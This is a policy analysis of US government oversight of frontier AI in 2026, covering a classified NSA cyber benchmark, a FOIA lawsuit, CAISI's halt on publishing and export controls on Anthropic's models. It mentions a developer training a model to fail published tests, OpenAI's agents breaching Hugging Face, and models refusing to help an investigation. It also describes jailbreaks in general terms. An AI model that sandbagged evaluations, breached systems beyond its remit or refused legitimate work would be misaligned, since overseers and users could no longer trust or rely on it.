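The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, mainly criticises the NSA Director's double role. Liu argues that an official who both sets the standard and decides which models meet it has too much authority, because there is no outside validation and nobody with the right expertise to catch mistakes. She also objects that the government has no established criteria for trusted partners, so it is impossible to assess whether an organisation qualifies. To address the double role, she proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evaluations and government agencies make the final decision.

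Testing mistakes are likely enough to take seriously. UK AISI's limit on computing may have hidden some of Claude Mythos Preview's capabilities, and its setup error on Zero Energy may have made OpenAI's models look more capable than they were. A US benchmark with a similar computing limit could put a model below the threshold even though a well-funded attacker could draw much more capability from it. Outsiders know of both problems because UK AISI published them. If the NSA made the same mistakes in a classified test, only officials and perhaps the developer could notice.

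CISA has its own cybersecurity specialists, and the NSA probably knows more about hacking than any private assessor, so the federation goes too far in suggesting that nobody involved has the expertise to catch errors. Many regulators also write standards and then apply them. The lack of independence is a better objection, because every official the Director must consult works for the same president and none of them can overrule the decision.

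The NSA may also have interests of its own, since it gathers foreign intelligence partly by breaking into computer systems. A model that finds unknown software flaws would help with that work, so the Director could have a reason to designate a model to get it early. There is no evidence that this has happened. The order allows for conditions on how the government uses a model, but any conditions officials agreed with developers are not public.

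Congress has no assigned role in checking the Director's decisions. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, pointed out that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Committees whose members and staff can see classified material could still ask questions, but nobody has to tell them that a designation has been made.

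### The case for a secret benchmark

Publishing a benchmark's tasks can make its scores unreliable. Suppose a model has the skill to solve 40 of the 100 tasks in the example above. If solutions to 30 of the tasks appeared online and the model memorised them in training, it would solve all 30, plus about 40% of the remaining 70. Its score would rise to about 58, even though it was no better at hacking. A developer that wanted to avoid designation could instead train its model to fail the published tasks.

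Publication can also help attackers. A realistic test may include unpatched software flaws, so publishing it would reveal them. Even if the tasks themselves were harmless, task-by-task results could help criminals choose a model, as with the nuclear and biological tests. Hickok, who is critical of the order, accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

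These are strong reasons to keep the questions private, but a test can be private without being classified. In its 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, UK AISI used 32 challenges from non-public sources and still published the scores. Keeping questions private in this way addresses the risk that models will be trained on them. Classification is justified when the questions draw on the government's own secrets, such as unreported flaws or the NSA's techniques. But Hickok notes that a developer's staff may not be able to learn how their own model did unless they have clearances, and many security professionals at companies that run critical infrastructure won't be able to either.

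### Which parts of the framework need secrecy

The argument for hiding the questions loses force as it moves to other parts of the framework.

| Part of the framework | Possible harm from publishing it | Case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Developers could train on them, and attackers could copy them | Strong |
| Exact threshold | A developer could aim just below it | Moderate |
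| Procedure, such as who tests, for how long and who decides | Very little, apart from where the government keeps the model | Weak |
| Names of participating developers | Some commercial embarrassment | Weak |
| Names of trusted partners | Thieves would learn who has early access | Moderate |
| Criteria for choosing trusted partners | Very little | Weak |
| Consequences of designation | None that is obvious | Very weak |

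Keeping the threshold secret may not hide it from the companies with the most reason to aim below it, because they submit the models and may learn their results. If a developer learned that its 64-point model was covered but its 58-point model was not, it would know that the threshold lay between 59 and 64. Secrecy hides the number more reliably from university researchers, who can do little with it. Officials could keep the exact score secret and still describe the threshold in words, for example as the ability to take over a weakly defended company network without human help.

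A list of trusted partners would help a foreign intelligence service steal a powerful model before its release, because a partner such as a local utility is probably easier to break into than OpenAI. This is a decent reason to withhold names while the partners have early access, but a much weaker one once the model is on general sale. It doesn't apply to the criteria for choosing partners, which could show whether officials choose them for their importance to public safety or for other reasons.

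Protect Democracy is worried about those other reasons. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that President Trump takes a close personal interest in how much companies donate to his political interests. The request gives no evidence that donations had affected any decision about an AI model, but outsiders would struggle to find out if they had without the criteria or the names.

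Secrecy about the consequences of testing is the hardest to defend, because an attacker would gain nothing from knowing them. Developers, their customers and Congress have good reason to know what happens when officials find that a model is dangerous, and whether a company that ignores the officials will face other measures.

### The lawsuit over the framework

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent almost identical requests to the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the framework's text, the companies involved and the legal authority behind it. It also requested the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse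 in which government and industry work together to find and fix software flaws. The White House had launched GOLD EAGLE in July under another section of the same order.

Protect Democracy asked the agencies to expedite its request, which the law requires when a group that mainly informs the public shows an urgent need. The agencies had ten days to answer the request for faster handling. On 17 August the cyber office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office said the request had to be submitted another way, and the two departments did not reply in time.

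Protect Democracy sued all four agencies on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington (case 1:26-cv-03064). It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to act before the case is decided. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and to hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September.

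The group had two main reasons to move quickly. The legal protections for companies that share information through GOLD EAGLE were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them, so legislators had to decide soon about a programme whose terms they had not seen. Developers also release new frontier models every few weeks or months, so the government would apply the framework several times before an ordinary lawsuit ended.

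It also drew a comparison with the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. OpenAI and independent evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks, while nobody outside the review could tell whether the government's framework tested for that kind of behaviour. The comparison is fair but limited, because OpenAI was explaining an already public attack on another company. Its openness in that case doesn't show how much it would reveal about a routine test.

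The complaint is weaker where it accuses the government of "deciding which models may be released", because that claim relies partly on the separate June order to Anthropic and not on section 3. The suit was also early, because the ordinary deadline of 20 working days for three of the four agencies did not expire until 4 September. On 1 September, the group could complain only that those three had not acted faster.

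Protect Democracy asked only for the rules, the names and the legal basis, and the case for keeping most of these secret is weak. It told the court that it wasn't seeking classified information, and specifically not the benchmark or the threshold.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House urging it to release the framework. Tim Harper, who works on election security there, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these issues.

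On 15 September, the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. It no longer asked for a list of every developer that had taken part in the review or been considered for it.

The government then refused to release anything. The cyber office sent the refusal on 30 October on behalf of all four agencies, with a Vaughn index, which lists each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. That doesn't necessarily mean officials broke the agreement, since such deals usually settle what an agency must search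 for and by when, and leave it free to claim exemptions afterwards.

| Record | Date | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | Classified information, another statute, internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | Internal deliberation |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | Classified information, another statute, confidential business information |

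None of the records is described as containing the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Either the agencies never wrote the terms down, their search missed them, or another body holds them.

### What each exemption would shield

**Exemption 1** protects records that officials have properly classified. The government wrote that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security", which is close to the legal wording for top secret. That claim makes more sense for a threshold or a description of the test, if the seven pages contain either, than for the number of days in a review.

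The claim is also hard to reconcile with what an official said when asked about the framework in August, that the government would not broadcast things just because they were unclassified. An anonymous remark to a reporter is weak evidence against a formal claim in a lawsuit, and officials can classify a document after someone has requested it if they follow a special procedure. But the White House also went through the framework with selected companies on 4 August. If people without clearances saw the text there, it would be much harder to argue that the whole document is secret. The messages about trusted partners raise a similar question, because officials could lawfully send classified names only to people with clearances, over an approved network.

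**Protection under another statute (Exemption 3).** The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to share information on cyber threats by protecting what they hand over. The Act could cover a company's report of a newly discovered flaw. But a customer list is not obviously information about a threat, and the government wrote the framework itself, so this looks like the weakest of the four grounds.

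The government applies Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential business information, only to the messages about trusted partners, not to the framework. The exemption is probably the government's best argument for withholding the names in those messages, because few companies want rivals to see their customer lists. It wouldn't protect the criteria officials used to approve some customers and not others.

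**Exemption 5** covers internal deliberation and combines several privileges. One protects drafts and advice that come before a decision, so that officials can speak frankly, and another protects confidential legal advice. Both fit the draft executive order, which includes discussion between the cyber office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. They fit the framework poorly, because an agency generally can't keep treating a policy as a draft after adopting it.

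The government also claims the presidential communications privilege, which covers confidential advice to the president. Courts have treated this privilege as harder to overcome than the others, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*. In a separate case about the legal memo on US boat strikes, a judge in autumn 2026 rejected the government's claims that the memo was protected as deliberation and legal advice, but was still considering the presidential privilege claim. The government may find that privilege harder to claim for rules that the White House showed to companies.

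The draft order is the only record the government identified on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. It dates from nine days before the president signed the final order and more than two months before officials finished the framework. Even if Protect Democracy won the draft's release, it might learn only what lawyers thought of an earlier version.

By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims. The law requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and the government says none of the 60 pages contains such a part. A judge can check this by reading the records in private, which would not take long for a seven-page framework. Judges usually defer to officials on what would damage national security, so Protect Democracy is unlikely to get the full text. The most it can realistically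 expect is probably a copy of the framework with the technical details blacked out.

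## The halt to public reports by the US institute

In June 2026, some of the officials writing the secret rules for the cyber benchmark told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The Wall Street Journal learned of the instruction from unnamed sources, and the administration has not explained it. CAISI still released two assessments of Chinese models in July, so either the halt had exceptions or officials didn't enforce it strictly.

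### What CAISI had published by spring 2026

CAISI's first two full reports covered American models. Its later ones examined Chinese models and used American ones for comparison.

| Date | Model | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Biology, hacking, software development, safeguards |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Biology, hacking, software development |
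| September 2025 | Three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek | General skill, cost, security, censorship |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI | General skill |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, software development, science, reasoning, mathematics, cost |

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the first one to promote American industry. He said in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that the report made it clear that "American AI dominates". Chinese models were also practical to write about because most were open-weight, so CAISI could download and test them without the developer's agreement and owed the developer no confidentiality.

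For its first DeepSeek report, CAISI compared three of the company's models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. These figures embarrassed DeepSeek but gave attackers little help, because the jailbreak was already in common use.

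The report on V4 Pro was more technical. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that DeepSeek could not have trained on. On one of these, a private software test, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can't easily check themselves in this way, and the testing involves almost no hazardous material.

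CAISI also explained how it combined the benchmarks into a single score. It estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, as if the models were students sitting an exam. The chance that a model of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty δ is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

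CAISI could be slow to publish results on Chinese models. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, "only for the results to languish internally". R1 came out in January 2025, the week President Trump took office, and CAISI's first public report on it followed about eight months later. The change of administration may explain part of the delay.

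### The June instruction

The Journal's story, carried by Hindustan Times, appeared about a week after the president signed the executive order on 2 June. According to people familiar with the matter, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to halt publication while the government carried out the order. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied this in the statement the Journal quoted. She said the whole administration was working closely together and praised Cairncross.

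The same sources said that White House officials had told CAISI to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while they completed the order. That instruction must have come earlier, because Reuters found the page missing on 11 May. The removal can't have protected any secrets, since a press release service still carried NIST's full text.

The Journal's sources also described a struggle inside the administration. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. Others, whom the Journal didn't name, were upset with him because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memo that the White House published the week before the story provides evidence that doesn't depend on anonymous sources. Its section on AI threats names security officials but not CAISI.

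OpenAI is the only company the Journal named as a defender of CAISI. The account of its private conversations with officials about preserving the centre's power again relies on unnamed sources, but OpenAI made the same case openly. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the centre could do sophisticated testing. OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer a tester it already knew, since national security officials might be quicker to slow a release. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could hold back innovation whoever ran it.

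### The two July assessments

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), released on 17 July, is 21 pages long. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight Chinese model, and CAISI judged it about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building exploits (working attacks on software flaws).

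GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI measured whether each model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. It kept the questions private, which is a reasonable way to warn the public about weak safeguards without publishing a list of useful questions.

CAISI also included hacking scores for American models. On a test of building exploits for flaws in Chrome's code, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41%, Claude Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%. The American models were tested with their developers' outer filters switched off.

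*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared six days later. Kimi K3 is a later model from Moonshot AI, which had already launched it and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The two institutes therefore warned the public a few days before anyone could download the weights, after which Moonshot could not recall them. Kimi K3 took over The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In tests on 41 browser flaws, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20.

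Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the halt or approved these two reports individually. Neither arrangement would be a ban on publishing American models' hacking scores, because CAISI printed those scores alongside the Chinese ones.

The Associated Press's November report that the centre had stopped publishing its research was too broad. A NIST news list includes guidance that the centre issued under its new name, CAISI, on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing.

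### Directors, money and the reporting line

CAISI's director, Collin Burns, left in April, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department in President Trump's first term, left in July after three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting director. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

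Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of its usual $10 million budget and one year's share of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times that total, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times the centre's usual budget. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million.

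The centre was renamed CAISSI after a September order directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on websites and in non-statutory documents (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*). The centre has no statute of its own, so the executive branch could rename it twice in about 16 months without asking Congress.

It is less clear whom the centre reports to. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, The Information had described a more definite plan, which Reuters summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Under that plan, three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office. A White House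 official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

A senior Commerce official also told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months before, which would be around April. If they accepted, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when he told it to stop publishing. The June instruction would then look more like a manager changing the centre's policy than one agency taking work from another. All of this comes only from unnamed officials.

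### Security or control

There is a good security argument for at least a pause. By spring 2026 the best models could take over simulated company networks, and the president's order had made measuring such skills a classified task led by the NSA. If CAISI had kept publishing hacking scores for the same models, a developer could have compared them with the NSA's decisions and estimated the secret threshold. The Journal's sources said the halt would last while officials carried out the order, which fits a pause to settle who may publish what. CAISI also continued to test models, so officials probably still trusted its staff to do that work.

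There is much less evidence that a civilian body couldn't protect the results. None of the reporting on the halt mentions a leak from CAISI. NSA staff already worked with it through the TRAINS Taskforce, and its agreements with developers supported classified testing. A security check before publication would have dealt with most of the risk, and the July reports suggest officials were willing to release some sensitive scores. UK AISI also kept publishing hacking results for American models, which reduced whatever protection the halt gave.

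The length of the halt is an even bigger problem for the security explanation. According to the White House, officials finished the review framework on 1 August, yet the centre was still not publishing its assessments in November. Protecting the classified benchmark may still be a reason to withhold particular scores, but it would not justify stopping all reports on models.

On the other reading, officials could stop CAISI from publishing because no statute protected it. The evidence for this is strong on how the halt was carried out. Officials apparently only had to give an instruction, and they announced neither the halt nor a reason for it. The AI Action Plan did not prevent this, because it was only a presidential policy and told CAISI to publish on Chinese models "as appropriate".

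The claim that officials wanted to hide inconvenient findings goes further, and no source reports that they suppressed or altered a particular result. The July reports also included findings that did not favor American AI. CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models, and the Kimi K3 report acknowledged that The Last Ones was no longer a test only a few models could finish. Burns's removal suggests that politics affected who ran CAISI, but it doesn't show that politics changed the staff's findings.

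A combination of the two readings probably fits the evidence best. Officials may have had a real security reason in June, and because CAISI had no legal duty to publish, they could let the halt continue after that reason weakened.

Some people think the centre's move towards the White House could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, the Associated Press reported. Transformer's account of a decision in June gives some support to the hope of prominence. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's newest models days before the government restricted them, but its findings had little influence on the decision. Staff who report directly to the people making such decisions might have more influence. Working close to a head of government doesn't have to stop an institute from publishing, since UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and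 the institute still publishes far more than CAISI. The case for expecting more money is weaker, because Congress sets the centre's basic budget and the White House can only ask for an increase.

### Congress's questions and the bills

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about the halt on 13 August. Khanna (2026) asked him to reply by 1 September and to justify the removal of both directors, the deletion of the May announcement and the block on assessments. He relied on press reports that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns, although Fall's departure was officially a resignation.

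Most of Khanna's letter concerns Chinese models. He objected that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on their propaganda and censorship. CAISI measured both for its 2025 DeepSeek report, but its GLM-5.2 report has no section on either. The findings it published on DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May also leave them out, so the omission began before the June instruction and must have had another cause.

In November, the Associated Press mentioned Congress's questions but did not report any answer. The White House did not respond to the AP's own specific questions about the centre.

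Five Democratic senators had sent a separate letter on 3 August about the government's limits on access to advanced models. They asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The same format would suit questions about CAISI, since an official can explain why the centre stopped publishing without revealing any test result.

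In August, Khanna and the senators belonged to the minority party and could not issue subpoenas on their own. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies and the White House's ties to industry among the subjects lawmakers have promised to investigate. The roundup doesn't mention the halt, but from January a committee could compel officials to explain it.

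Two proposals from the old Congress would give the centre a basis in law. The House Science Committee worked on the AI Security and Innovation Act in late June. According to Transformer, the bill would write CAISI's role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. The Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license private organisations to audit AI models. As of July, its sponsors had not introduced it as a bill, and it had lost most Democratic support over a clause overriding state laws.

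A statute would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre or move its work elsewhere, and more stable funding might help it keep staff. But a statute alone would not prevent another halt, because the centre would still belong to the Commerce Department, whose secretary could tell it not to publish unless the law said otherwise. Transformer's account of the two proposals mentions no duty to publish. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Energy Department, which has national security expertise and supercomputers, but that department's NNSA has published no results from its tests of Claude.

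## The 2026 restrictions on access to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the Trump administration went beyond testing new models and restricted who could use them. It used export law to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for 18 days, and it asked OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6 from most customers for almost two weeks. Government testers examined the models in both cases, but no published test result explains either decision.

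### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

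Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and that they found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic also claims that the government explicitly approved the release.

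On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that users could jailbreak the models. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Decoder reported that at least five other companies contacted senior officials.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models. At 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to do so, citing a national security threat without giving details, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic refused. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied both in the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's foreign employees.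 Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

### The use of export law

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs an export licence. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would normally require.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is an odd basis for a worldwide order that would also have stopped a Canadian engineer in San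 Francisco from using Fable 5.

A bigger legal problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Users send questions over the internet and receive answers, but never hold the model. The Commerce Department concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it has none.

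The department could argue that access lets a foreign rival copy a model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the export rules accept a similar risk elsewhere. Sharing a program in the form that computers run is not a "deemed export" to a foreigner in the United States, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back to the source code. Lawfare, a legal publication, instead called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, so a court may never settle the question.

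### How the suspension ended

Lutnick removed the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger of the model reaching the wrong people, and that he had judged the safeguards appropriate. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

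Anthropic had meanwhile worked with the government to train a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well Fable 5 would resist a different attack. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to help with tests, computing power for government research, and prompt warning of significant jailbreaks.

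These terms don't match the order very well. The order restricted foreigners' access, yet Anthropic's account of the settlement includes no nationality checks. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a second reason for the order besides the jailbreak, which was concern about China. If officials did have that concern, the published terms don't specifically address it.

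### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 while they built the voluntary review framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it began a preview for selected customers. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to include 20 partners and that Sam Altman told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) gives a milder description from OpenAI, which said that it shared names and the government gave feedback. The messages about trusted partners that the government withheld from Protect Democracy begin the day before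 both this preview and the partial return of Mythos 5, so some may show how officials handled the first customers.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the strongest version of the model found flaws in the code of the Chrome and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI accepted the access restrictions as a short-term step but opposed making them permanent, partly because they kept the model from people who defend computer systems.

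OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light" after CAISI tests and meetings, for which OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official's statement matches the text of the June order, but the government had just forced a competitor's product off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than advice.

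| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage at which officials acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| Form of the restriction | Export licence requirement | Request from two White House offices |
| Immediate effect | No customer could use either model | Only approved partners had access |
| Length | 18 days, or 14 for approved users of Mythos 5 | 13 days |
| Reported government tests | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards | CAISI tested the model before its wide release |
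| Source for those tests | Anthropic | One unnamed person |

### Whether test results influenced the decisions

The administration says that evidence drove the order to Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of other parts of the department and named CAISI. S&P Global (2026) also reported that he admitted the order had not gone through a review by other agencies, which he said the law didn't require. In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a White House official said that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof". Another told Politico that export controls were "a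 last resort" after hours of talks, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

None of these officials described a test result. Kessler's reference to CAISI is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If they thought so before 12 June, weak safeguards seem a poor reason for the order. But they may have reached that view later, or thought the safeguards were strong but not strong enough for this model. Transformer reported that CAISI had little influence on the decision, which also casts doubt on Kessler's version.

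Anthropic argues that Amazon's technique exposed no special capabilities. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried on the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate.

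That doesn't fully answer the government's concern. GPT-5.5 is less capable at hacking than Mythos 5, so a hole in its safeguards exposes less. The important question is whether someone who got past Fable 5's safeguards with a simple request could go on to reach the dangerous capabilities behind them. Anthropic says they could not. It set its classifiers to block many harmless requests close to the dangerous ones, as a safety margin, and argues that Amazon's technique only got through requests within that margin.

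Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. By Anthropic's tests, Amazon's technique would score low for added capability. It might score higher for ease, since Anthropic describes it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic and the government could therefore have disagreed about how dangerous the technique was even if they agreed on what it did.

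CAISI or the NSA could have settled much of this by trying to extend Amazon's technique into a serious attack. If they tried, they could now publish a short summary at little risk, because Anthropic has blocked the technique. They would only need to state whether they got further than Amazon, and when they found out.

### Evidence or politics

Without that result, nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether a decision was based on evidence or politics. There are reasons to suspect politics. The administration had already told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. After the June order, an official told Axios, "They screwed us," and complained that people who had wanted to give Anthropic another chance now felt betrayed. But David Sacks alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the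 jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it. Officials who believed that would have had a security reason to be angry.

OpenAI's treatment gives some support to the security explanation. OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration but still had to limit a model with strong hacking skills. However, it received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's, which could reflect favouritism or simply the fact that OpenAI agreed and had not yet launched its model. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in Fortune that the country now had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

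Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick on 18 June for the department's technical evaluations and the standard of evidence it had used. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, from the office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, gives 26 June as the deadline for Lutnick's reply. Kessler provided neither the evaluations nor the standard in testimony three weeks after that deadline.

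### The senators' letter of 3 August

Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly then sent a longer set of questions to six senior officials, including Lutnick, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. They warned of a "black-box U.S. Government process" and asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

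Several of their nine questions would help separate evidence from politics. They asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates an unacceptable risk, whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking, and how a company can rebut or appeal a finding. They also asked how officials record the changes they request from a developer, including informal requests backed by the threat of export controls. Officials could answer most of these questions without revealing how to jailbreak a model. It is unclear whether officials replied.

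The senators argued that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models, though they did not oppose all restrictions. They pointed out that the shares of one Chinese AI laboratory roughly doubled after the Anthropic order. This is weak evidence, since share prices rise for many reasons and the increase doesn't show that any customers switched. In their more concrete example, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because American models refused to help. But the senators did not show that government pressure had caused those refusals.

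### Power over release and developers' candour

One argument against giving testers power over release is that developers would stop being frank with them. In 2025, when neither AI institute could block a launch, Anthropic let both institutes attack several early versions of its classifiers before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. A developer that expects a ban may not show testers its unfinished defences.

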